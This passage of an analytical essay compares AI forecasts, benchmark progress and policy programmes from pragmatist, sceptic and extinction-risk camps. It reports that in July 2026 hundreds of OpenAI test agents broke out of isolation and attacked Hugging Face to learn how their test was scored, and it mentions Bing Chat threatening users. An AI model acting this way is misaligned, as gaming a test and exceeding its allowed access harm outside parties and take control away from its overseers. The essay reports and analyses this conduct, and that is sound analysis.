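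His better argument is about limits outside the computer. In the same talk he distinguished recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and said that none of them implies the others. An AI that designs its own successor can't shorten a clinical trial that has to follow thousands of patients for years. It also can't forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny errors in a chaotic system grow too fast.

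Medicine is a weaker example than the weather. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. An AI that was twice as good at choosing drugs that succeed would double the number of new medicines from the same number of trials, even if each trial took as long as it does now.

### Danger before diffusion

The slow spread of AI protects people only from harms that depend on its adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were only taking part in a test, so the attack didn't require redesigned factories, new labour laws or a hospital's approval.

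The two could reply that giving an agent tools and a network connection is a form of deployment. That would preserve the principle but make it much less reassuring, because this kind of deployment can take an afternoon. The slow stages in their account involve changes to work and society, and a system that does damage from inside a laboratory goes through none of them.

In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if anyone achieved recursive self-improvement. They also said that their arguments about the economy and about safety barely overlap, so readers can accept one set without the other. The calculation about bottlenecks gives strong reason to doubt that a new model will replace the world's office workers next year, but almost no reason to think that the laboratory training that model is safe. This may be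 why Narayanan now suggests regulating fully automated AI research.

### Can people refuse a normal technology?

The opposite objection is that the thesis gives AI too much credit. Audrey Watters writes about technology in education, where teachers often hear that a new tool is coming whether they want it or not. In her November talk, *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), she asked what had changed since Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier book, *AI Snake Oil*. She denied that AI now works as advertised and suspected that people had grown used to false claims.

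She credits the pair with resisting stories in which technology has all the agency and humans have none. But in her view the word "normal" implies another story, in which science and technology move inevitably towards progress. She draws on the historian David Noble, who argued in *Forces of Production* that engineers are not neutral servants of progress, because they cannot practise their profession without the approval of owners and government agencies. Corporate and military interests therefore shaped industrial automation in post-war America. If people see AI as the latest step in a natural sequence, they have less reason to ask who chose it or whether to accept it.

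Watters misreads one point in the essay. She takes "normal" to include "mundane", which Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly deny. Rejecting technological determinism is also one of their core premises. But in their guide they write that AI "is not going away", and they mostly advise institutions on how to adapt. That advice is little help to a school board that wants to know whether it may refuse AI.

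Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of history supports Watters's case more than she acknowledges. They mention that accidents turned the public in many countries against nuclear power and severely limited its use. Nuclear power was a normal technology by their definition, and Austria voted in 1978 not to switch on a reactor it had finished building at Zwentendorf.

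## Whose predictions about AI have held up?

Since 2022, sceptics have mostly underestimated what AI systems would be able to do, and enthusiasts have mostly overestimated how soon they would transform work. People who fear that AI could cause human extinction have predicted its capabilities better than the sceptics, and they foresaw the kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026. But nothing so far has tested their main claim, that a superintelligence could kill everyone.

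Many well-known statements about AI can't be checked because they give no date for what they predict. No result could contradict the subtitle of Narayanan and Kapoor's June 2024 essay, "Scaling will run out. The question is when." When Wang wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence was arriving, Common Dreams also quoted the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who wrote that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming". Neither Wang nor Prescod-Weinstein gave a year. Bender's claim that language models don't understand text is hard to check because people disagree about what understanding is.

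The predictions in the table are specific enough to check. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made his prediction. Terence Tao is one of the world's leading mathematicians, and FrontierMath is a test of very hard math problems. The superforecasters took part in the 2022 tournament on extinction risk.

| Who | When | Prediction | What happened |
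|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | His institute would create superhuman AI by 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | It didn't |
| Hinton | 2016 | AI would outperform radiologists within five or perhaps ten years, so hospitals should stop training them | By 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016 |
| LeCun | January 2022 | No model trained only on text would learn that an object moves with the table it stands on | ChatGPT could answer such questions within about a year |
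| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3 percent chance of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Models from two companies reached gold-medal scores in July 2025 |
| Marcus | March 2024 | No huge advance that year, price wars, no cure for false answers, modest corporate adoption | Mostly right |
| Musk | April 2024 | AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | It didn't happen |
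| Tao | November 2024 | The hardest FrontierMath problems would resist AI for several years at least | AI solved nearly all of an even harder set within two years |
| Altman | January 2025 | Agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change companies' output | Most firms still reported no effect on profits in August 2026 |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months | Claude wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's own merged code in May 2026, by the company's count |
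| Narayanan and Kapoor | April 2025 | AI wouldn't greatly outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests | Doubtful after a 2026 experiment on donations |

People remember bold predictions that failed better than dull ones that came true, so a list like this can't measure anyone's overall accuracy. The tournament is a fairer test because everybody answered the same questions. The superforecasters gave the gold medal a 2.3 percent chance and the AI experts gave it 8.6 percent, both of which were low. The same superforecasters put the chance of extinction through AI at 0.38 percent. Their miss on the medal is a reason to trust that estimate a little less, although someone who underestimates AI's progress may still judge its danger correctly.

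Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only image reading and had been wrong about the timing. Radiologists also advise other doctors and talk to patients, so software that reads scans well doesn't do the whole job. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. That forecast is still open, but the Stanford researchers who track young workers still found no widespread displacement in August 2026.

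In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems beat champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction seem much less likely to hold, but doesn't quite refute it, because giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests.

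### Puzzles and proofs

In the summer of 2025, Marcus drafted a list of things language models did badly. They miscounted letters, made illegal chess moves and struggled in unfamiliar situations. He saw no evidence that they could outcompete human scientists, and said it "beggars belief" that all these problems would be solved within 24 to 36 months. That period ends in mid-2027 at the earliest, but some items on the list already look outdated.

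ARC-AGI-3 tests how models cope with unfamiliar circumstances, using small games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 99.9 percent when it ran inside software with OpenAI-designed features for managing its working memory. The 62.7 percent score is better for comparing models because it comes from software that doesn't favour any company. The foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

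Scores on FrontierMath rose even faster. On its hardest tier, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems in July 2025, and Astra solved 97.6 percent in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Between the two results, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, corrected errors affecting 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, and the tier shrank from 50 problems to 43, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But even if 42 percent of the original problems had been impossible, a perfect model would still have scored 58 percent rather than 5.

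That autumn, AI companies also claimed to have solved problems whose answers nobody knew. Most of these claims came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, September: the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down | Proof published in Lean; mathematicians believe it is correct |
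| OpenAI, October: 722 manuscripts answering 377 open questions | Partly unverified; many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI says the others may contain errors |
| Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, November: the Riemann hypothesis | Two Lean organisations certified the proof; no prize decision yet |
| Alpöge, November: a generalised Riemann hypothesis | Claimed in the same work, but outside the joint certificate |

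The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of prime numbers, is the most striking case. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had improved a related result but couldn't settle the hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* notes that some forecasters had expected it to remain unsolved until 2035, and that Tao suggested in October that people and AI might solve it by 2050. Alpöge published his proof on 20 November.

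The proof is about 17 million lines of code long, far more than anyone could read. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative ran it through several independent checking programs and declared "full confidence" in it the next day. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a solution, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

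The critics' old description of AI as a machine that produces plausible text doesn't fit these results, because Lean rejects merely plausible arguments. Marcus's doubt that AI could outcompete scientists is also out of date in this field. Alpöge chose the direction of the work, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

Mathematicians have learned less than the headlines suggest, though. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said OpenAI's 166-page manuscript "is not written for humans", in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). James Maynard of Oxford made a similar point about the Riemann proof, which no human yet fully understands, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check an answer immediately, while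 a doctor or a manager may wait months to find out whether an answer was right.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, produces the numbers that forecasters quote most. It pays skilled people to complete software tasks, records how long they take, and has AI agents try the same tasks. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it is likely to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a fitted curve gives this figure. In a simple form, the curve is:

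chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^k)

The number k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, an agent with a 12-hour horizon completes half of all 12-hour tasks, 80 percent of 3-hour tasks and 92 percent of one-hour tasks. If the curve held for even shorter tasks, the agent would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about 7 minutes or less. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because it would need many more tasks to measure one.

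*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Even people close to the work have been too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative.

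The estimate she was reacting to had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few tasks that long, and it often has to guess how much time people would need for them. In March METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noisy task lengths might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30 percent, but it couldn't rule out anything from no cut to 60 percent. It considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time, so it could give only a lower bound, "at least 16 hours", for Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026.

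The people METR times also know little about the project in advance, like a new employee or a freelancer, so someone who knows the code would often be faster. The horizon applies mostly to software. In a January note, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, and a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

METR's data also partly address Narayanan's complaint that tests don't show how an agent fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

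On 20 November METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but judgement lagged behind coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

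OpenAI's records of its own research work suggest how large the gap is between AI performance on tests and on real work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports the share of tasks that agents finished without human help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

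If agents complete slightly less than half of the tasks that take 2 to 4 hours, their horizon on this work is probably no more than about 3 hours. METR's tests had suggested at least 16 hours for a model tested in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures like these to argue that popular extrapolations are badly misleading and that the gap is widening. He is right that there is a gap, but whether it is widening depends on how reliable an agent has to be. Naam requires agents to succeed 80 percent of the time, and by that standard progress between June and October was slow. But agents did better on tasks of 4 to 8 hours in October than on tasks half as long in March, so at a lower level of reliability, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months.

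### Adoption and productivity

The evidence on adoption favours people who expected slow change. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. At that pace, half of all firms would be using AI by about 2031, although adoption often speeds up in the middle. A firm that uses AI for one small purpose also counts the same in this measure as one that has rebuilt itself around AI.

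Large companies are moving faster. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Managers were describing their own companies and have reasons to sound modern, so the flat profit figure is more convincing than the rising figure for agents.

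AI's effects should appear first in software, and the numbers there fit Narayanan's account of work surprisingly well. He had guessed that coding is a third of the job of making software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that coding activity rose by 180 percent and releases by only 30 percent. If coding became 2.8 times as fast while everything else about making software stayed the same, Amdahl's law implies that coding is about 36 percent of the job. The match is partly luck, because activity isn't the same as speed and 180 percent is the top of the range.

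The economist Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, wrote in Mint that AI may solve a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, but his bank still can't offer a chatbot that sorts out a failed transfer. But he also thinks society isn't ready for a large-scale rollout, which could come quickly if AI companies send their own engineers into banks and other firms.

Lee Vinsel, who coined the word *criti-hype*, also finds that adoption looks ordinary. In a talk to historians in November, published as Vinsel (2026), *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, he called it "totally normal, and boring even". He argues that hype makes people experiment, a few early users show others what is possible, and most people wait until a tool is plainly useful. They trust their own experience more than advertising, so they drop what doesn't work. But he said we now know that AI tools are useful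 for historical research, which some critics of hype won't concede.

Vinsel's description fits organisations better than individuals. Individuals took up ChatGPT quickly, and it had 800 million weekly users less than three years after its launch. Vinsel and the forecasters who expect rapid change could both accept that number, because typing a question into a chatbot changes very little about how a firm works.

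### Can AI do AI research?

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume that AI can take over AI research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested this assumption in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using what they call shadow evaluations. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented processors and access to the web. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

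The authors gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the agents lacked judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

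The agents also made poor use of good criticism. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that human experts later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. In fifteen rounds of revision, their own reviewing tool never accepted a draft. A check on one of the papers with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar failures.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. The researchers included Narayanan and Kapoor, who have a thesis to defend, though the group released the reviews and the material from the paper that had since become public. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested. A larger uncertainty, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, is how much AI development needs open-ended research. If companies can improve their models mainly by raising measurable scores, agents with poor judgement could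 still speed up that work a great deal.

Anthropic's own figures show rapid delegation of AI research to Claude, but no explosion in the pace of development. In a September post on measuring that pace, the company said that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It also found no sustained doubling of its pace.

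Seven weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's researchers had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

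The main estimate, 1.9 times the earlier pace, comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was able to include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. These newer models may explain much of the difference from Anthropic's September finding. Staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence.

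Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to verify but said that publishing the details could help others go faster. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

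A real acceleration still seems more likely than none, since METR had access to the data and hadn't expected to find much. That counts against people who dismissed recursive self-improvement as science fiction. But AI is still far from improving itself without human help, because people choose the problems and judge the results.

### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo and his co-authors' scenario is unusually easy to check because it gives numbers and months. In early 2026 they graded its predictions for 2025 and concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of their descriptions of events were on track. For example, they had expected agents to score 85 percent on a standard coding test by mid-2025, but the best model that summer scored about 75 percent. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, a development the scenario predicts for April 2027, two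 years after its publication, would arrive in May 2028.

By November, readers disagreed about whether reality was behind the scenario or ahead of it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, took METR's doubling as a sign that events were several months ahead. Naam thought the scenario dramatically overestimated AI. Mowshowitz looked at how fast a company improves its models, measured on tests with clear answers, while Naam looked at the length of real tasks that agents complete. The scenario depends on both growing quickly, because an AI that runs a laboratory has to do messy work as well as pass tests.

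### The attack on Hugging Face

On 26 August METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published investigations of the July attack alongside OpenAI's report. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

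People who fear that AI could cause human extinction had predicted something like this for years. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources and resist interference, because both help to achieve the goal. Agents that broke into another company to learn about a score fit the general idea that a machine may pursue its goal in ways nobody approved. But nothing in the investigators' account of the motive suggests a plan to escape permanently or to hurt people, which the argument for extinction also depends on.

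Newport sees the incident as negligence, and compared the test to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one would win a navigation challenge before it crashed. Negligence explains why the agents could get out, but not why hundreds of them joined an attack on a company outside the test. The incident also counts against Marcus's 2025 remark that he could hardly find any domain in which language models truly acted without human intervention.

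Agents don't always behave this way. Kirgis and colleagues searched the agents' logs for signs of hidden or misrepresented results and found none. The agents had repeatedly given up attractive claims that their own experiments contradicted.

The incidents companies have disclosed so far fit Newport's forecast of hacking rather than catastrophe, but they would look the same if a catastrophe were still ahead. Hubinger's estimate is also hard to test. Humanity's survival to 2036 wouldn't prove him wrong, because a risk somewhat above 10 percent leaves an almost 90 percent chance of survival.

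## What do the pragmatists want governments to do?

Governments have to make AI policy before anyone knows whose forecasts are right. Narayanan and Kapoor advise them to choose measures that will help, or at least do little harm, however AI turns out. They want governments to gather better evidence, strengthen society against shocks and help people put AI to good use. They oppose most attempts to limit who may build powerful models. Other critics of AI hype would rely more on lawsuits, bans or a new regulator. People who fear that AI could cause human extinction think the pragmatic approach leaves too little time.

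### A programme for more than one future

In their 2025 essay for the Knight Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor ask for *robust* policies, which stay useful or at least harmless if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They argue that a compromise between the two camps won't work, because a measure that guards against one danger can worsen another. Containing a superintelligence, for example, would require central control over AI, while protecting people from terrorists, autocrats and exploitative companies requires keeping power dispersed. They also think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject, such as that superintelligence is near.

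The table applies the robustness test to four kinds of measure.

| Measure | If AI stays normal | If superintelligence is near |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Helps | Helps |
| Better security for hospitals and power grids | Helps | Helps, though perhaps not enough |
| Open models and competition | Spreads useful tools and power | Could put an uncontrollable system in many hands |
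| Licences and bans on open models | Concentrates power | Might help to contain it |

The test counts against open models as well as licences. Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to promote open models cautiously and be ready to change course. That may be sensible, but it depends on their view of which future is more likely, and the test was supposed to make such a view unnecessary.

Better evidence would make these policy choices less risky. Researchers know very little about how criminals use AI, for example. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on questions like this, including joint studies by researchers who disagree. They also want anyone judging an AI policy to consider how it would affect the evidence researchers can gather. Open models let outsiders study the risks, while closed models make it easier for a company to monitor how people use them.

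*Resilience* is a society's capacity to limit, absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source. The legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens contrast it with three other ways of governing a new technology: analysing risks in advance, taking precautions before harm is proven, and holding people liable for harm afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can identify AI's risks well enough before release to rely on either of the first two. They think liability works better, but victims may struggle to prove what caused their injuries. The resilience measures they propose include protecting the free press, hiring technical experts in government and setting up early-warning systems.

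Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to help useful adoption, because AI's slow spread delays its benefits. In the US, a 2000 law made electronic signatures valid and helped online commerce grow, and clear federal rules in 2016 encouraged businesses to use small drones. For AI, they suggest training workers, publishing government data and taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts. But they don't want officials to rush, citing a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law.

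Pragmatists dislike rules that label whole fields, such as insurance or welfare, as high-risk, because the label covers both a program that refuses claims and one that only reads scanned forms. They also want lighter duties for systems under some human oversight than for fully automated ones. The Dutch benefits scandal is a warning about the second proposal, because officials who can't see how a model reached its result provide little real oversight.

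### The case against nonproliferation

*Nonproliferation* policies limit who may build or hold powerful AI models. Examples include licences for developers, export controls on chips, and bans on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such limits can last. Many organisations already publish their code, data and training methods, and the cost of building a model of a given ability keeps falling. Criminals can ignore a licensing law. A government would have to watch more and more people to keep the limits effective.

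The pragmatists also think nonproliferation creates its own dangers. A few companies would control the market, and only their staff could study the models closely. If thousands of products ran on the same model, one flaw could expose them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Windows.

A rough calculation shows when this argument works. Suppose that each year there is a 10 percent chance that attackers exploit a flaw in any given model. If ten industries share one model, attackers have a 10 percent chance of hitting all ten together. If each industry uses a different model and the flaws are unrelated, attackers still hit one industry a year on average, but the chance that they hit all ten falls to one in ten billion, while the chance that they hit at least one rises from 10 to 65 percent. A society should therefore use different models if it can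 survive one failure at a time, but as few powerful models as possible if a single failure could kill everyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor see the same preference for central control inside products. For example, a company might let a chatbot read a user's search history to judge whether a request is malicious. They argue that such measures give AI systems more access and autonomy, which would make a superintelligence more dangerous.

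### Two ways to stop a cyberattack

Suppose someone wants to use AI to find flaws in a hospital's software and break in. A government that relies on nonproliferation would license developers, forbid open-weight releases of capable models and require public models to refuse hacking requests. A government that relies on resilience would assume that attackers will eventually get a capable model, and would pay people to find and fix the flaws first.

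Narayanan and Kapoor defended the second policy in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* in May 2026. Their main precedent is the *fuzzer*, a program that feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers and similar tools have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive tools because defenders know their own systems and have better access to them.

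The precedent is encouraging but incomplete, because a fuzzer only finds flaws, whereas the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face two months after the essay appeared also carried out the break-in. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a smooth transition either. They recall that 15-year-olds once brought down major shopping sites, and they worry about schools, hospitals and power grids that can't defend themselves. They want to protect these with AI-assisted test attacks and bug bounties, which are rewards for people who report flaws.

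Restrictions can still help if defenders use the extra time to repair their software. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. If the gap is four months and a hospital needs six months to repair its software with the new model's help, starting immediately leaves it exposed for two months, instead of the six it would face if it waited until attackers had an equally good model. An article in Lawfare, written after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, recommended using such models to repair software before hackers could get access to the models. It compared this layered approach to aviation, where regulators approve each new aircraft and also set rules for pilots, maintenance and passengers.

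Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access might help in the short run and that testing before release can give defenders time. Their disagreement with supporters of nonproliferation over cyberattacks is therefore mostly about where to put the effort. They would take the same approach to biological weapons, screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, because those checks work whether or not the attacker used AI.

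### What makes an intervention extraordinary?

The May 2026 essay was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI and jobs but not their account of safety. Thompson thought AI's unexpected new abilities justified "extraordinary" rules against selling products that are too dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance by emergency declaration. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification should be. They consider export controls on chips modest by that standard. But they think effective nonproliferation would eventually require control over open models and even published research, and they ask its supporters to state where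 they would stop.

The pragmatists use nuclear weapons to show how hard nonproliferation is. It has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it was enforceable partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no such physical bottleneck for AI. Supporters of export controls could answer that training the largest models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make. Chip supply is a real bottleneck for frontier models, but restricting it does little to control a capable model that people have already downloaded.

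Their other precedents are attempts to restrict information. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalised posting bomb-making instructions online. Congress later passed a narrower version, which covered people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually lifted those restrictions, and encryption made online banking possible.

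The attack on Hugging Face weakens part of this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor were mainly discussing criminals who misuse a company's product, but in July OpenAI's own agents did the damage. A rule about how OpenAI tests its agents would burden the party responsible. Governments also act before harm more often than the word "extraordinary" suggests. For example, they routinely require proof that a drug is safe before anyone may sell it.

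Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have neglected resilience. It requires money from Congress, cooperation between agencies and action by thousands of hospitals and schools, whereas a president can restrict a few companies almost single-handedly. They respond that America should repair its ordinary policymaking, which it will also need for every later technology. They may be right, but their programme depends on competent government and will offer little protection until America has one.

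### Other programmes for the near term

Gebru wants authorities to enforce existing liability laws. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused technology leaders of trying to escape those laws. Enforcement needs no new theory of AI, and it gives companies a reason to be careful. But it mostly begins after someone has been harmed, and compensation cannot undo a catastrophe.

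In AlgorithmWatch's 2025 paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp call for assessments of how a system may affect people's rights, a say for those people, and investigations of how AI works in particular places. The group's research before German and Swiss elections found that chatbot safeguards against misinformation failed to recognise regional candidates. Companies had designed the safeguards around better-known politicians, or at least hadn't tested them with local ones.

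The pragmatists take long-term risks seriously but object to putting superintelligence at the centre of policy. They think longtermist calculations let hypothetical future people outweigh every present injustice. This objection doesn't apply to the argument that the stakes are high enough even if we count only people alive today, but their doubts about the probabilities do.

The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, focuses on corporate power. Its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, calls for clear bans on the most harmful uses of AI, supports organised workers and says companies should have to prove their products are safe. Marcus wants a new agency to carry out the pre-release review he proposed to the Senate in 2023. The agency would also monitor AI systems after their release and have the authority to recall them.

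| Programme | Main tool | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Evidence and resilience | Many institutions must act together |
| Gebru | Existing liability law | Victims must first suffer harm and prove its cause |
| AlgorithmWatch | Rights assessments and public participation | Someone must act on the findings |
| AI Now Institute | Bans and limits on corporate power | Rich companies will resist |
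| Marcus | An agency with prior review | The agency needs expertise and independence |

These proposals conflict in places. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to help AI spread, while the AI Now Institute questions whether public priorities should centre on AI at all. The agency Marcus proposes could keep a product off the market, which comes close to the licensing that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose. Gebru relies on liability, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider useful but too uncertain to be the main safeguard.

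The pragmatists all want governments to act on present harms now. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) adds a practical reason to start there: researchers have limited resources. That justifies setting priorities, but the safeguards against catastrophe that need the fewest resources may still be worth adopting early.

### If there is no second chance

Resilience looks inadequate to anyone who expects the first serious failure of a superintelligence to leave no one alive to recover. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, expresses the worry that officials will treat AI as a normal technology and fail to grasp the danger. The AI Futures Project also rejects the idea that governments needn't prepare for risks that aren't immediate.

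Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the same defences protect against a hostile person and a misaligned machine, because both would have to break into the same banks and power grids. They also argue that nonproliferation is more fragile. If a government relies on keeping dangerous models rare, one theft or one cheaper training method can defeat the plan, and society will have no other defences ready.

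This argument is convincing for an AI of roughly human ability. But resilience measures such as a well-defended power grid might do very little against the far more capable machine that Yudkowsky expects. In that case, only a worldwide ban on building the machine would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor have good reasons to doubt that governments could enforce one, which weakens the case for nonproliferation.

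### How much evidence is enough?

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 other researchers, including Narayanan, issued a statement on evidence-based policy. They warned on a Stanford RegLab page that passing significant legislation without clearly understanding the risks might do more harm than good.

The following February, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that requiring a high standard of proof before regulating can prevent people from obtaining that proof. Companies hold much of the evidence and publish what suits them. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies spent decades asking for more research while their products continued to cause harm.

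A short record without accidents can also mislead, because it is weak evidence against a large risk and almost no evidence against a small one. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Even if every flight had carried a 28 percent chance of disaster, a shuttle would complete nine in a row about one time in twenty.

Casper and his co-authors distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce the label sooner, because the label produces information.

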